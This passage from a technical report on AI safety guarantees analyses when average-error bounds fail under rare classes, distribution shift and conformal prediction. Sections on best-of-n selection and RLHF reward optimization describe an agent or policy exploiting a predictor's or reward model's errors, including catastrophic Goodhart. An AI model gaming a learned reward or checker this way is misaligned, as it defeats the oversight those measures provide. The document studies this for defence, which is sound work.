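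### How far better training would have to go

Better training lowers ε, but the bound protects a rare class only when ε is very small. For a class that makes up one query in a million, ε has to fall below 0.0000069 nats before the bound excludes anything, which is a reduction by a factor of about 1,450 from 0.01. Limiting the class's mean excess loss to 0.1 nats requires an ε of 0.0000001, a reduction by a factor of 100,000.

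Clipping keeps outputs at or above 0.001, so the loss is at least 0.001 nats when the event is certain not to happen. If more than 0.7% of queries have certain answers, ε can't fall below 0.0000069 unless the developer allows more extreme outputs, which raises the largest possible loss.

Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, suggest how hard this reduction would be. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) gives an exponent of 0.34 for language models trained with the best balance of size and data, so the reducible part of the loss falls as N^(−0.34), where N is the number of parameters. If ε followed this curve, reducing it 1,450-fold would take about two billion times as many parameters. With unlimited data, the exponent is 0.46 and the factor is about seven million. The curve may not hold that far, and better methods could change it,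 but a developer can't count on either.

The case for better training is stronger if we consider what training tends to do, not just what the average guarantees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model in which a network learns separate skills in order of how often it needs them, and its loss is the total frequency of the skills it has yet to learn. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common skill is proportional to 1/i². A network that has learned every skill needed at least once in a million queries has about 780 skills, and the remaining skills account for 0.078% of queries. If the excess loss on each of those queries is 6.9 nats, ε is about 0.005. That is 780 times the level below which ε/p guarantees an excess loss under 6.9 nats for a class of one in a million, so a rare class can be safe in practice long before the average guarantees it. However, the network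 in this model still fails completely on every rarer skill.

Huang and colleagues find a similar order of learning. They prove that, for a mixture of regression tasks, the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest frequency multiplied by size. A rare task made up of many small features therefore comes last. They also trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text with new tasks mixed in, and only the larger models learned the infrequent, complex tasks. In narrow networks trained on the regression tasks, updates from common tasks erased most of what the network had learned from a rare example before the next rare example arrived. So better training reaches rarer classes, but the remaining error tends to be concentrated in rare ones, which makes the bound ε/p tight.

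The average loss can also improve while the loss on some queries gets worse. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a training exercise in which the model predicts text from partly masked input. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the mean loss from 3.347 to 3.317 nats per token (a word or part of a word). The loss fell by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of tokens but rose by at least 1 nat on 5.4%. These are losses on single outcomes, so they don't show how the excess loss changed on each query.

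To protect a particular class, a developer can raise p instead of lowering ε, by giving the class a fixed share of the training and test queries. Another option is a worst-group training objective, which minimises the highest loss of any group. If contamination questions made up 10% of the distribution on which the developer measures ε, an ε of 0.01 nats would limit the mean excess loss on those questions to 0.1 nats, however rarely operators ask them.

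## When the queries change or are chosen by a search

An average measured on one set of queries can also limit the error on another set, as long as the two are not too different. Suppose a developer measured ε on queries drawn with probability P_old(x), and operators now ask query x with probability P_new(x). The density ratio w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x) is how many times more likely the query has become. The new average excess loss is the sum of P_new(x)e(x) over all queries, and P_new(x) equals w(x)P_old(x), so

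new average = old average of w(x)e(x)

If no ratio exceeds W, then w(x)e(x) is at most We(x) on every query, because excess loss is never negative. Therefore

new average ≤ Wε

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, use the same two steps for squared error.

Suppose night-time schedules make up 2% of test queries but 40% of queries in use, and nothing else changes. The ratio of frequency in use to frequency in testing is 20 for a night-time query and 0.61 for a daytime one. If ε is 0.01 nats, the new average is at most 0.2 nats, which it reaches only if all the excess loss falls on night-time queries. A developer who has measured the two groups separately can calculate the new average instead of only bounding it. If the averages are 0.05 nats at night and 0.0092 nats by day, the new average is about 0.026 nats.

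The limit for a rare class is the special case where every new query comes from a class of mass p and the mix within the class stays the same. The ratio is then 1/p inside the class and zero outside, so Wε becomes ε/p. The tail average from the previous section also limits the new average. Among new distributions with ratios of at most W, the worst one puts all its weight on the 1/W of old queries with the highest excess loss, so the new average can't exceed the mean over those queries.

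The derivation assumes covariate shift, meaning that the query frequencies change but e(x) stays the same for each query. That assumption can fail if the reference is the true probability. Suppose a sensor reading is ten times as likely with contamination as without it. If 1% of samples are contaminated, the reading implies a 9% chance of contamination. If contamination rises to 10% of samples, the same reading implies 53%, and a predictor that still returns 9% is wrong. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) shows how to estimate the ratio of new to old outcome frequencies for this kind of change without labelled examples from the new setting. The problem doesn't arise if the reference is the posterior given a fixed dataset, because asking different questions doesn't change the posterior.

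### Limits that tolerate a few large ratios

The largest ratio can be infinite even when the change is mild. Suppose water pressure is normally distributed, with a mean one standard deviation higher in use than in testing. At x standard deviations above the old mean, the ratio is exp(x − 1/2), which has no maximum. Wε then gives no limit, although only about 0.6% of new queries have a ratio above 20.

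One solution is to assume the worst about those few queries. If clipping caps the excess loss at 6.9 nats, then for any cut-off c,

new average ≤ cε + 6.9 × (share of new queries with a ratio above c)

With a cut-off of 20, this gives 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 nats.

Another solution uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The new average exceeds ε by the old average of (w(x) − 1)(e(x) − ε). If M is the old average of w(x)² and σ is the standard deviation of e(x) over the old queries, then

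new average ≤ ε + σ√(M − 1)

For the pressure example, M is 2.72. If σ is 0.03 nats, the limit is 0.049 nats.

A third approach measures the change by D, the KL divergence of the new query distribution from the old one, which is the new average of ln w(x). Let A be the old average of exp(λe(x)) for some positive λ. A is at least the new average of exp(λe(x))/w(x). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln A is at least λ times the new average of e(x), minus D. Rearranging gives

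new average ≤ (D + ln A)/λ

The table applies these limits to both examples, with ε = 0.01 nats.

| Measure of the change | What the developer must know about the loss | Night-time queries rise from 2% to 40% | Mean pressure rises by one standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest ratio | Its average | 0.2 nats | No limit |
| Average squared ratio | Its average, and a standard deviation of 0.03 | 0.091 nats | 0.049 nats |
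| KL divergence | The average of exp(20e(x)) is at most 2 | 0.080 nats | 0.060 nats |

The last two rows allow larger ratios but require more information about the tail of the loss. If the developer knows only ε and the cap of 6.9 nats, σ could be as high as 0.26, and the Cauchy–Schwarz limit for the pressure example rises to 0.35 nats. The KL divergence in that example is 0.5 nats, which, given only the same two values, allows a new average of 0.95 nats. The average reaches that level if the predictor loses 6.9 nats on 0.145% of old queries and nothing on the rest, and the new distribution raises the share of those queries to 13.8%.

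If the loss has no cap, limiting the KL divergence between the old and new query distributions may not limit the average loss. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity has a heavy tail, meaning one that falls more slowly than any exponential, then some distributions arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence have an arbitrarily high mean. If the tail is light, a bounded divergence keeps the mean bounded, and the change in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

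Suppose the share of queries with an excess loss of at least t is 0.000025/t² for every t above 0.005, which makes the average, ε, 0.01 nats. A new distribution could raise the share with a loss of at least 1,000 nats to one in a thousand. The average would then rise to about 2 nats, with a KL divergence of only 0.017. Raising the share with a loss of at least a million nats to one in a million would also bring the average to about 2 nats, but with a divergence of only 0.00002. Queries with larger losses need less extra probability to raise the average by the same amount, so a smaller divergence is enough.

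### New kinds of query and unknown ratios

If a query had zero probability in testing, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is infinite, and ε doesn't limit its excess loss. If 1% of new queries are of this kind, they can raise the average excess loss by as much as 0.069 nats with clipping, and by any amount without it. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every possible new query was also possible before. For text, a developer can formally meet this condition by giving every string at least a tiny probability, but the ratios may then be extremely large. Developers can't tell by testing whether a query's probability is zero or one in a trillion, so they may prefer a system that abstains on unfamiliar inputs.

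Ratios also grow quickly when many features change at once. Suppose a query has 20 independent, normally distributed features and each feature's mean shifts by half a standard deviation. The average squared ratio is then exp(20 × 0.25), or about 148. With σ = 0.03, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is 0.37 nats. With 100 such features, the limit is about 8,000 nats.

The developer usually has to estimate the ratios from samples of old and new queries. A common method is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability s that a query is new, the estimated ratio is s/(1 − s). This ratio is 99 for s = 0.99 and 999 for s = 0.999, so a small error in s can change it tenfold.

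In high dimensions, adding data reduces the error slowly. Xu and colleagues prove that, with n samples, the squared error of their estimate falls roughly as n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the ratio is. This is close to the best possible rate in general. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data in 4 dimensions and about 67 million times as much in 100.

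Perhaps surprisingly, their other results suggest that a developer can sometimes do without the ratios. They study regression models trained on N examples from the old distribution, and ask how much larger the squared error is on new queries:

- If the ratio's tail over old queries falls at least exponentially, the error grows by at most a factor proportional to ln N, plus a small remainder.
- If the ratio grows no faster than a power m of the size of the input, the factor is proportional to (ln N)^m. This requires a finite average squared ratio and inputs with light tails.
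- If the ratio grows exponentially, as in the pressure example, the factor can be larger but still grows more slowly than any power of N. The inputs must then have tails about as light as those of a normal distribution.

In simulations, the uncorrected model sometimes did better than models trained with weights, even when the weights used the true ratios. These results are useful for choosing a training method, but they contain unspecified constants, so the operator can't use them to calculate a limit in nats.

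Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate unbounded ratios of the new query density to the old one and use them as training weights. They first estimate the ratio of the new density to the density of a mixture of old and new. This ratio can't exceed 2 when the mixture is equal. They then truncate the estimate and convert it to the new-to-old ratio. The method needs the new-to-old ratio to have a finite moment of some order above 2, and the mixture ratio to be smooth. To learn almost as fast as if the ratios were known, it also needs many more unlabelled queries than labelled ones. At the lowest smoothness the theory allows, 1,000 labelled examples require on the order of a million unlabelled queries from each distribution. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratios to adjust prediction sets.

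### The best of n candidates

An AI agent can also change the query distribution by choosing what to submit. Suppose it generates n candidate valve schedules independently from the distribution on which the developer measured ε, and submits one for approval. It can submit schedule x only if x is among the n candidates, which has probability at most nP_old(x). The density ratio is therefore at most n, whatever rule the agent uses to choose, so the average excess loss on submitted schedules is at most nε.

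With ε = 0.01 and a maximum loss of 6.9 nats, this limit is vacuous beyond 690 candidates. The true worst case is lower, because a search over 690 candidates may find no bad one. If the predictor has the maximum loss on 0.145% of queries, the search has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, which gives an average loss of 4.4 nats. No predictor with the same ε and maximum loss can have a higher average.

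| Candidates | nε | Worst case with a cap of 6.9 nats | Limit if the average of exp(20e(x)) is at most 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 690 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | vacuous | 6.9 | 0.73 |

The last column uses the KL limit because the divergence is at most ln n when no ratio exceeds n. If the tail is light enough, the guarantee remains useful even after a search over a million candidates.

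The actual damage depends on how the selection rule relates to the predictor's errors. If the agent picks the cheapest schedule and cost is unrelated to those errors, the average excess loss stays at ε. Picking the schedule with the lowest predicted harm is much riskier. Suppose the predictor returns 0.005 instead of 0.5 on one schedule in 200 and is exactly right on the others, none of which has a harm probability below 0.01. Its average excess loss is 0.0098 nats. An agent that submits the lowest-scoring of 100 candidates will submit a wrongly scored one 39% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, this rises to 99%. The search favours schedules whose harm the predictor underestimates, even if the agent does not intend to deceive the operator.

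A search that doesn't draw its candidates from the old distribution has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that scored highly on a model of human preferences. The log-probability of their best sequence under a chat model was about −1,340 nats, so random sampling from the chat model would need around 10^582 attempts to find it. A search that can reach any query can find the worst one, so only a guarantee that covers every query limits the error.

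### Optimising a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) creates this problem on a large scale. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may have a small average error on its training data, but training the language model shifts its responses towards those with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates.

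In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) measure the damage by regret, the gap in true reward between the resulting policy (a rule for choosing actions) and the best one. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

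These two results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data. Suppose a harmful policy uses only actions that make up 0.1% of the training data. A reward model can give all of them the highest possible score, score everything else correctly, and have an average error of at most 0.1% of the reward range. To rule this out, the average error has to be small compared with the share of the data made up of the harmful policy's actions, much as ε has to be small compared with p for a rare class. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

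Developers usually apply such a penalty, based on the KL divergence from the original language model. Kwa and colleagues examine when it is enough. They treat predicted reward as true utility plus an error, and assume that each step adds a token with no randomness from the environment and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If predicted reward has a heavy tail under the original model, some policies have arbitrarily high predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility has a light tail, these policies become no more useful than the original model as the divergence shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

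The result is better if the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails. If utility also has no upper limit and the predicted reward is continuously distributed, the utility of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when they replace the penalty with a filter that accepts only responses above a reward threshold. As the threshold rises, expected utility returns to its original level if the error is heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error has a very light tail. Both filter results assume independence and further conditions on the tails.

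Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. The gradient-guided search also did not find a way to gain much reward at a small KL divergence. A policy that used the search's best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

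The theorems show that damaging policies exist close to the original model, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They add that error and utility are probably not independent in practice, so the reassuring theorems may not apply. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state, instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness when it is applied to state visits.

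A bounded reward prevents infinite losses, as does clipping the predicted probabilities for log loss. But the bound may still be too high to be useful. The earlier rise from 0.01 to 0.95 nats happened under a cap of 6.9 nats.

### Taxi routes under detours

A change of queries can expose errors that don't show up in an average. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models learned to predict the next direction. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths after the map's distances were randomly altered, and a third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid.

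The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the replacement was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the share of the random-walk model's routes that were valid fell to 51% at the 75% level.

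Density ratios help explain the difference. A shortest path almost never contains a wrong turn, so a route with even one detour had a probability close to zero in the first model's training data. Random walks contain many odd turns, which keeps the ratio for each turn smaller, but these ratios multiply along a route. If each forced turn is three times as likely in the test as in training, a route with ten forced turns has a ratio of about 59,000.

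Legal turns are also a weaker test than excess loss. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also tried to reconstruct a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and the resulting map contained impossible streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

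In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute that conclusion for the random-walk model. They examined the model's internal activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy, and editing the model's internal representation of its position changed its next move accordingly. The model failed mainly because it lost track of where it was on the map.

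This happened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, a situation that training rarely covered. Such states made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes but 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations, a density ratio of 54. In that test, 8.5% of routes included an illegal move. That share fell to 2.7% when the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the correct position. So a predictor can contain the right information and still give bad answers when the queries change.

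Better training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained new models on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. With random detours on 75% of turns, a standard transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95%, as did one that learned to predict several turns ahead. The tests differed, so directly comparing these figures with the earlier 74% is unreliable. But all of the new models scored 100% for legal next turns on ordinary routes, so a developer could not have used that measure to tell which would handle detours best.

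### Orbits and forces

A change in the kind of question can be harder still. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted future positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, which follows from the masses and positions by Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

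Questions about force had zero probability in the original training, so the model's small error on positions did not limit its error on force. The hope was that a model this good at predicting orbits had learned the law behind them and would need only a few examples to apply it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. When it could use only two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When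 it could use a hundred, the R² for force was about 0.9, but they could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly.

The model that used a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately. A developer who chose between the two models by their average error would pick the one that represents force less precisely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model with the more precise force representation would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also used a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues. Finding a quantity in a model's activations doesn't show that the model will use it to answer a new question.

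## Coverage on average and coverage for a given input

Some predictors return a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set will contain the right one. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can add such sets to almost any predictor. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the predictor or the data distribution, but it holds only on average over queries. Statisticians have worked out in detail how close such a guarantee can come to holding for a single query.

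### Split conformal prediction step by step

Suppose a model predicts the water pressure in a district after a valve change, and the operator wants intervals that contain the true pressure 80% of the time. Barber and colleagues describe split conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Set aside some past cases that the model did not train on. Suppose this calibration set contains nine cases.
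2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one. In order, the errors are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 bar.
3. Multiply the target coverage by the number of cases plus one, and round up. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth smallest error, 0.6 bar.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it. If the model predicts 3.0 bar, the interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6.

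The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. Suppose the nine old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true pressure. A poor model produces wide intervals, but they still have 80% coverage. The argument fails if an agent searches for valve schedules that the model misjudges, because those schedules are not exchangeable with the old cases.

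For 95% coverage, step 3 would require the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite interval at that level needs at least 19 calibration cases.

Full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside but requires a lot of computation. It adds each candidate answer to the data in turn, refits the model and keeps the candidate if its error is not unusually large. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe this as a permutation test of whether all the cases are exchangeable. The prediction set contains the answers that the test does not reject. They also use testing theory to derive a known converse, that any method with guaranteed coverage for every exchangeable distribution must be a form of conformal prediction and therefore shares its limits.

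Knowledge of the data still makes the sets smaller. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) ranks candidate answers by their probability under a Bayesian posterior. The resulting sets have the promised coverage even if the model and prior are wrong. An ordinary Bayesian interval is specific to the query, but its stated probability comes from the posterior, so its real coverage may be lower if the model is wrong.

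### What the average hides

Statisticians call this promise marginal coverage because it averages over inputs. Conditional coverage is the same promise for each fixed input. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who gives patients 95% intervals for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. This happens if 4% of patients are under 25 and the intervals are right for about 99% of the others.

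Marginal coverage also averages over the datasets a developer might have collected. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, study how much coverage can vary between datasets. An earlier result of Vovk's limits this variation for split conformal prediction. With a target miss rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration cases, the true miss rate is at most 8.9% for at least 95% of datasets. With 100,000 cases, that limit falls to 5.4%. Bian and Barber prove that full conformal prediction has no such guarantee when inputs are continuous, because some learning algorithms make it miss almost every time on nearly 5% of large datasets. Collecting more calibration data makes the average coverage of split conformal prediction more reliable, but does not improve coverage for the patients under 25.

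### Why conditional coverage needs assumptions

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that is not an atom (an input with positive probability). A continuous distribution has no atoms.

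Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof. It compares the real distribution with a second one that differs only at a single input x₀, which is not an atom. Under the second distribution, the answer at x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between −K and K, so 95% coverage there requires an interval that includes, on average, at least 95% of that range. The training data almost never include x₀, so they look the same under both distributions. The method therefore produces intervals that are just as wide, on average, under the real one. K can be as large as we like, so the expected length at x₀ is infinite.

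If the number of possible answers is finite, the sets can't be infinite, but they are no more useful. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the average size of the sets at x₀ is at least as large as it would be for a method that ignores the data and returns every possible answer 95% of the time and nothing otherwise.

The theorem does not apply to methods that assume something about the distribution. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise of constant spread, the textbook regression interval has exactly 95% coverage at every input. Smoothness is a weaker assumption that can also help.

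The theorem does not seem to apply to text queries, because text is discrete and every query that can occur is an atom. If the same query occurs often enough, a developer can calibrate on its past outcomes alone. But 95% coverage requires at least 19 such outcomes, and collecting them for a query with a probability of one in a million takes about 19 million cases on average.

The proof also extends to rare atoms. If x₀ has probability p, a sample of n cases includes it with probability at most np, so the two worlds produce different data with at most that probability. The set at x₀ must therefore contain, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α − np of the possible answers, where α is the permitted miss rate. If a query has probability one in a billion and the sample has 100,000 cases, np is 0.0001. A 95% set must then contain at least 94.99% of the possible answers on average, so the exception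 for atoms makes almost no difference.

### Confidence intervals for a probability

For a yes-or-no question, a prediction set can contain only "yes", only "no" or both, so the operator of a valve system learns very little from it. If the true probability of harm is 0.05, the set containing only "no harm" has exactly 95% coverage for that query. If the probability is 0.5, even a method given this value must usually return both answers for the same coverage. The operator would learn more from a confidence interval for the probability, such as 0.03 to 0.08.

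Barber found in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) that such intervals can't be both short and free of assumptions. This holds even if the interval only has to contain the true probability with probability 1 − α on average over queries. If no single input has positive probability, any method that achieves this coverage for every distribution must also produce intervals that contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α.

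To see why, imagine two worlds. In the first, every query has a 0.5 probability of harm. In the second, a coin toss has already settled each query, so its probability of harm is either 0 or 1. If no query repeats, the data look the same in both. A valid method has to include the settled value in the second world, so it has to include 0 or 1 just as often in the first. Measured loss can't distinguish the two worlds either. A predictor that always returns 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats per query in both, but that loss is avoidable only in the second.

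Barber calculates the shortest possible average length of these intervals. The table shows this length for the case where every query has the same true probability.

| True probability | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more data can't make the intervals shorter than this minimum. For a true probability of 0.01 and 95% coverage, the intervals that achieve the minimum run from zero to a random point between 0 and 0.2. They contain 0.01 exactly 95% of the time, but the upper end provides no information about the query.

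The result concerns true probabilities. This limit does not apply if the reference is instead the posterior given a fixed dataset, as in the Scientist AI proposal, because a calculation then determines the correct answer. Such an answer is harder to check, however.

Repeated queries can make short intervals possible. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study inputs that take roughly M different values, after excluding the rarest, and prove that short intervals are possible only if M is much smaller than n², where n is the number of cases. Within that limit, the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

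The threshold is n² because the method relies on pairs of cases with the same input. With M equally likely inputs, a sample contains about n²/(2M) such pairs. Where an input repeats, the method compares the average outcome with the predicted probability and subtracts the difference expected from chance. It uses the result to estimate the predictor's average squared error, then calculates a single width for all queries from that estimate. The guarantee is therefore still an average over queries, including many that never appeared in the data.

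Suppose a developer has 100,000 cases, and each query consists of 20 independent details, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are about a million possible queries, so about 90% of them never appear in the data. But the sample contains nearly 5,000 pairs of cases with matching queries, and M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) is about 0.1. With 40 details, there are about a trillion possible queries, and the sample will probably contain no matching pairs. Real text has far more variety, although the common queries may be few enough for the method to work on them.

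### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues study a weaker goal than coverage for each input, which is to guarantee coverage of 1 − α (95% when α = 0.05) in every group with mass at least δ. A simple solution is to require marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. The probability that a case falls in a given group and its interval misses is then at most αδ. Dividing by the group's mass, which is at least δ, gives a miss rate within the group of at most α, as with the bound ε/p.

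With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. Barber and colleagues call the result extremely wide, but the added width depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, 99.5% intervals are only 43% wider than 95% ones. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for every group of mass 0.1% requires 99.995% intervals, which are about twice as wide as 95% ones. If the share of errors above a size s falls as 1/s², the 99.5% and 99.995% intervals are 3.2 and 32 times as wide as the 95% ones. The 99.995% intervals also need at least 19,999 calibration cases to be finite.

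Barber and colleagues then prove that no method does much better. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest expected length of any intervals with marginal coverage 1 − a under the true distribution, including intervals designed by someone who knows that distribution. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α in every group of mass at least δ, for every distribution, then whenever the inputs have no atoms,

expected length ≥ the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

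Setting c to 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length of the best possible intervals for the simple solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a method that uses even wider intervals but sometimes returns an empty set at random. This can't reduce the expected length much, because the fraction in front is never below 1 − α. In the example, the expected length is at least 95% of the length of the best 99.5% intervals.

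The requirement is demanding because "every group" includes collections of inputs with nothing in common. A patient may want accurate intervals for people of a similar age and medical history, but has no reason to care about a scattered set of inputs that happens to contain most of the method's failures.

### Groups chosen in advance

If a developer names a few separate groups in advance, split conformal prediction can guarantee coverage in each group by calibrating on that group's cases alone. If a group makes up 0.01% of queries, the developer would have to draw about 190,000 queries at random to get the minimum of 19 calibration cases. But the guarantee requires exchangeability only within the group, so the developer can collect those cases deliberately. This makes the method practical for a short list of dangers the developer can already name.

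When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate an error threshold for each group and give each query the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. The resulting intervals are close to the best of this type if the collection of groups is simple enough, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. Balls in d dimensions, which represent sets of similar inputs, have a VC dimension of d + 1.

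Their result requires the VC dimension to be at most a constant times δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of calibration cases. For 100,000 cases and δ = 1%, this limit is about 7.5 times the constant. Language models represent text with vectors of a thousand or more numbers, and balls in 1,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,001. If the constant were 1, the result would require roughly 30 million cases for these balls at the same δ. If almost every set of 2n + 2 points can be divided in every possible way, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is again no better than the simple solution.

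*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a more flexible method. The developer chooses a family of functions, each describing a way the query frequencies might change, and the method fits a threshold that varies with the query. If the family consists of all combinations of finitely many basic functions, coverage is exactly 95% under every change the family describes. Functions that equal 1 inside a group and 0 outside it give 95% coverage in each group, even when the groups overlap. For richer families, the guarantee is only approximate.

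*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that developers using this method usually don't know which changes to expect, and that the stronger guarantee can produce sets too large to be useful. The method also has to calculate a new threshold for every query.

### Changes with known density ratios

When the query distribution changes in a known way, weighted conformal prediction can restore marginal coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) applies it when the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. The method weights each calibration error by its density ratio. It also gives the new query a weight, which it conservatively assigns to an infinite error. The threshold is the error below which 95% of the total weight lies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses weights in the same way when the frequencies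 of the answers change instead.

In the earlier example, night-time schedules rise from 2% to 40% of queries, so their density ratio is 20. With 100 calibration cases, the total weight is about 100. A new night-time query adds 20, which is about 17% of the new total. This exceeds the permitted 5%, so the query's interval is infinite. With 1,000 cases, 20 of them at night, the interval can be finite, but at most one of the 20 night-time errors can lie above the threshold, so the operator is relying on very few night-time cases.

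*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a formula for how much coverage varies between large calibration sets. The variation depends mainly on the density ratios of the queries that the intervals miss. In the night-time example, coverage with 100,000 weighted cases varies as much as it would with about 5,200 ordinary ones if all the misses occur at night, or about 98,000 if they all occur by day. Safety-critical failures are likely to resemble the night-time misses if they occur in situations that were rare in the calibration data.

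The same weights can bring the guarantee closer to a single input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives more weight to calibration cases near a chosen point, which yields coverage for a query drawn at random near it. If the neighbourhood is small, this should be close to conditional coverage at the point, but few calibration cases will get much weight. The guarantee is specific to that point, so the method has to recalculate all its intervals for each new point.

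### Multicalibration

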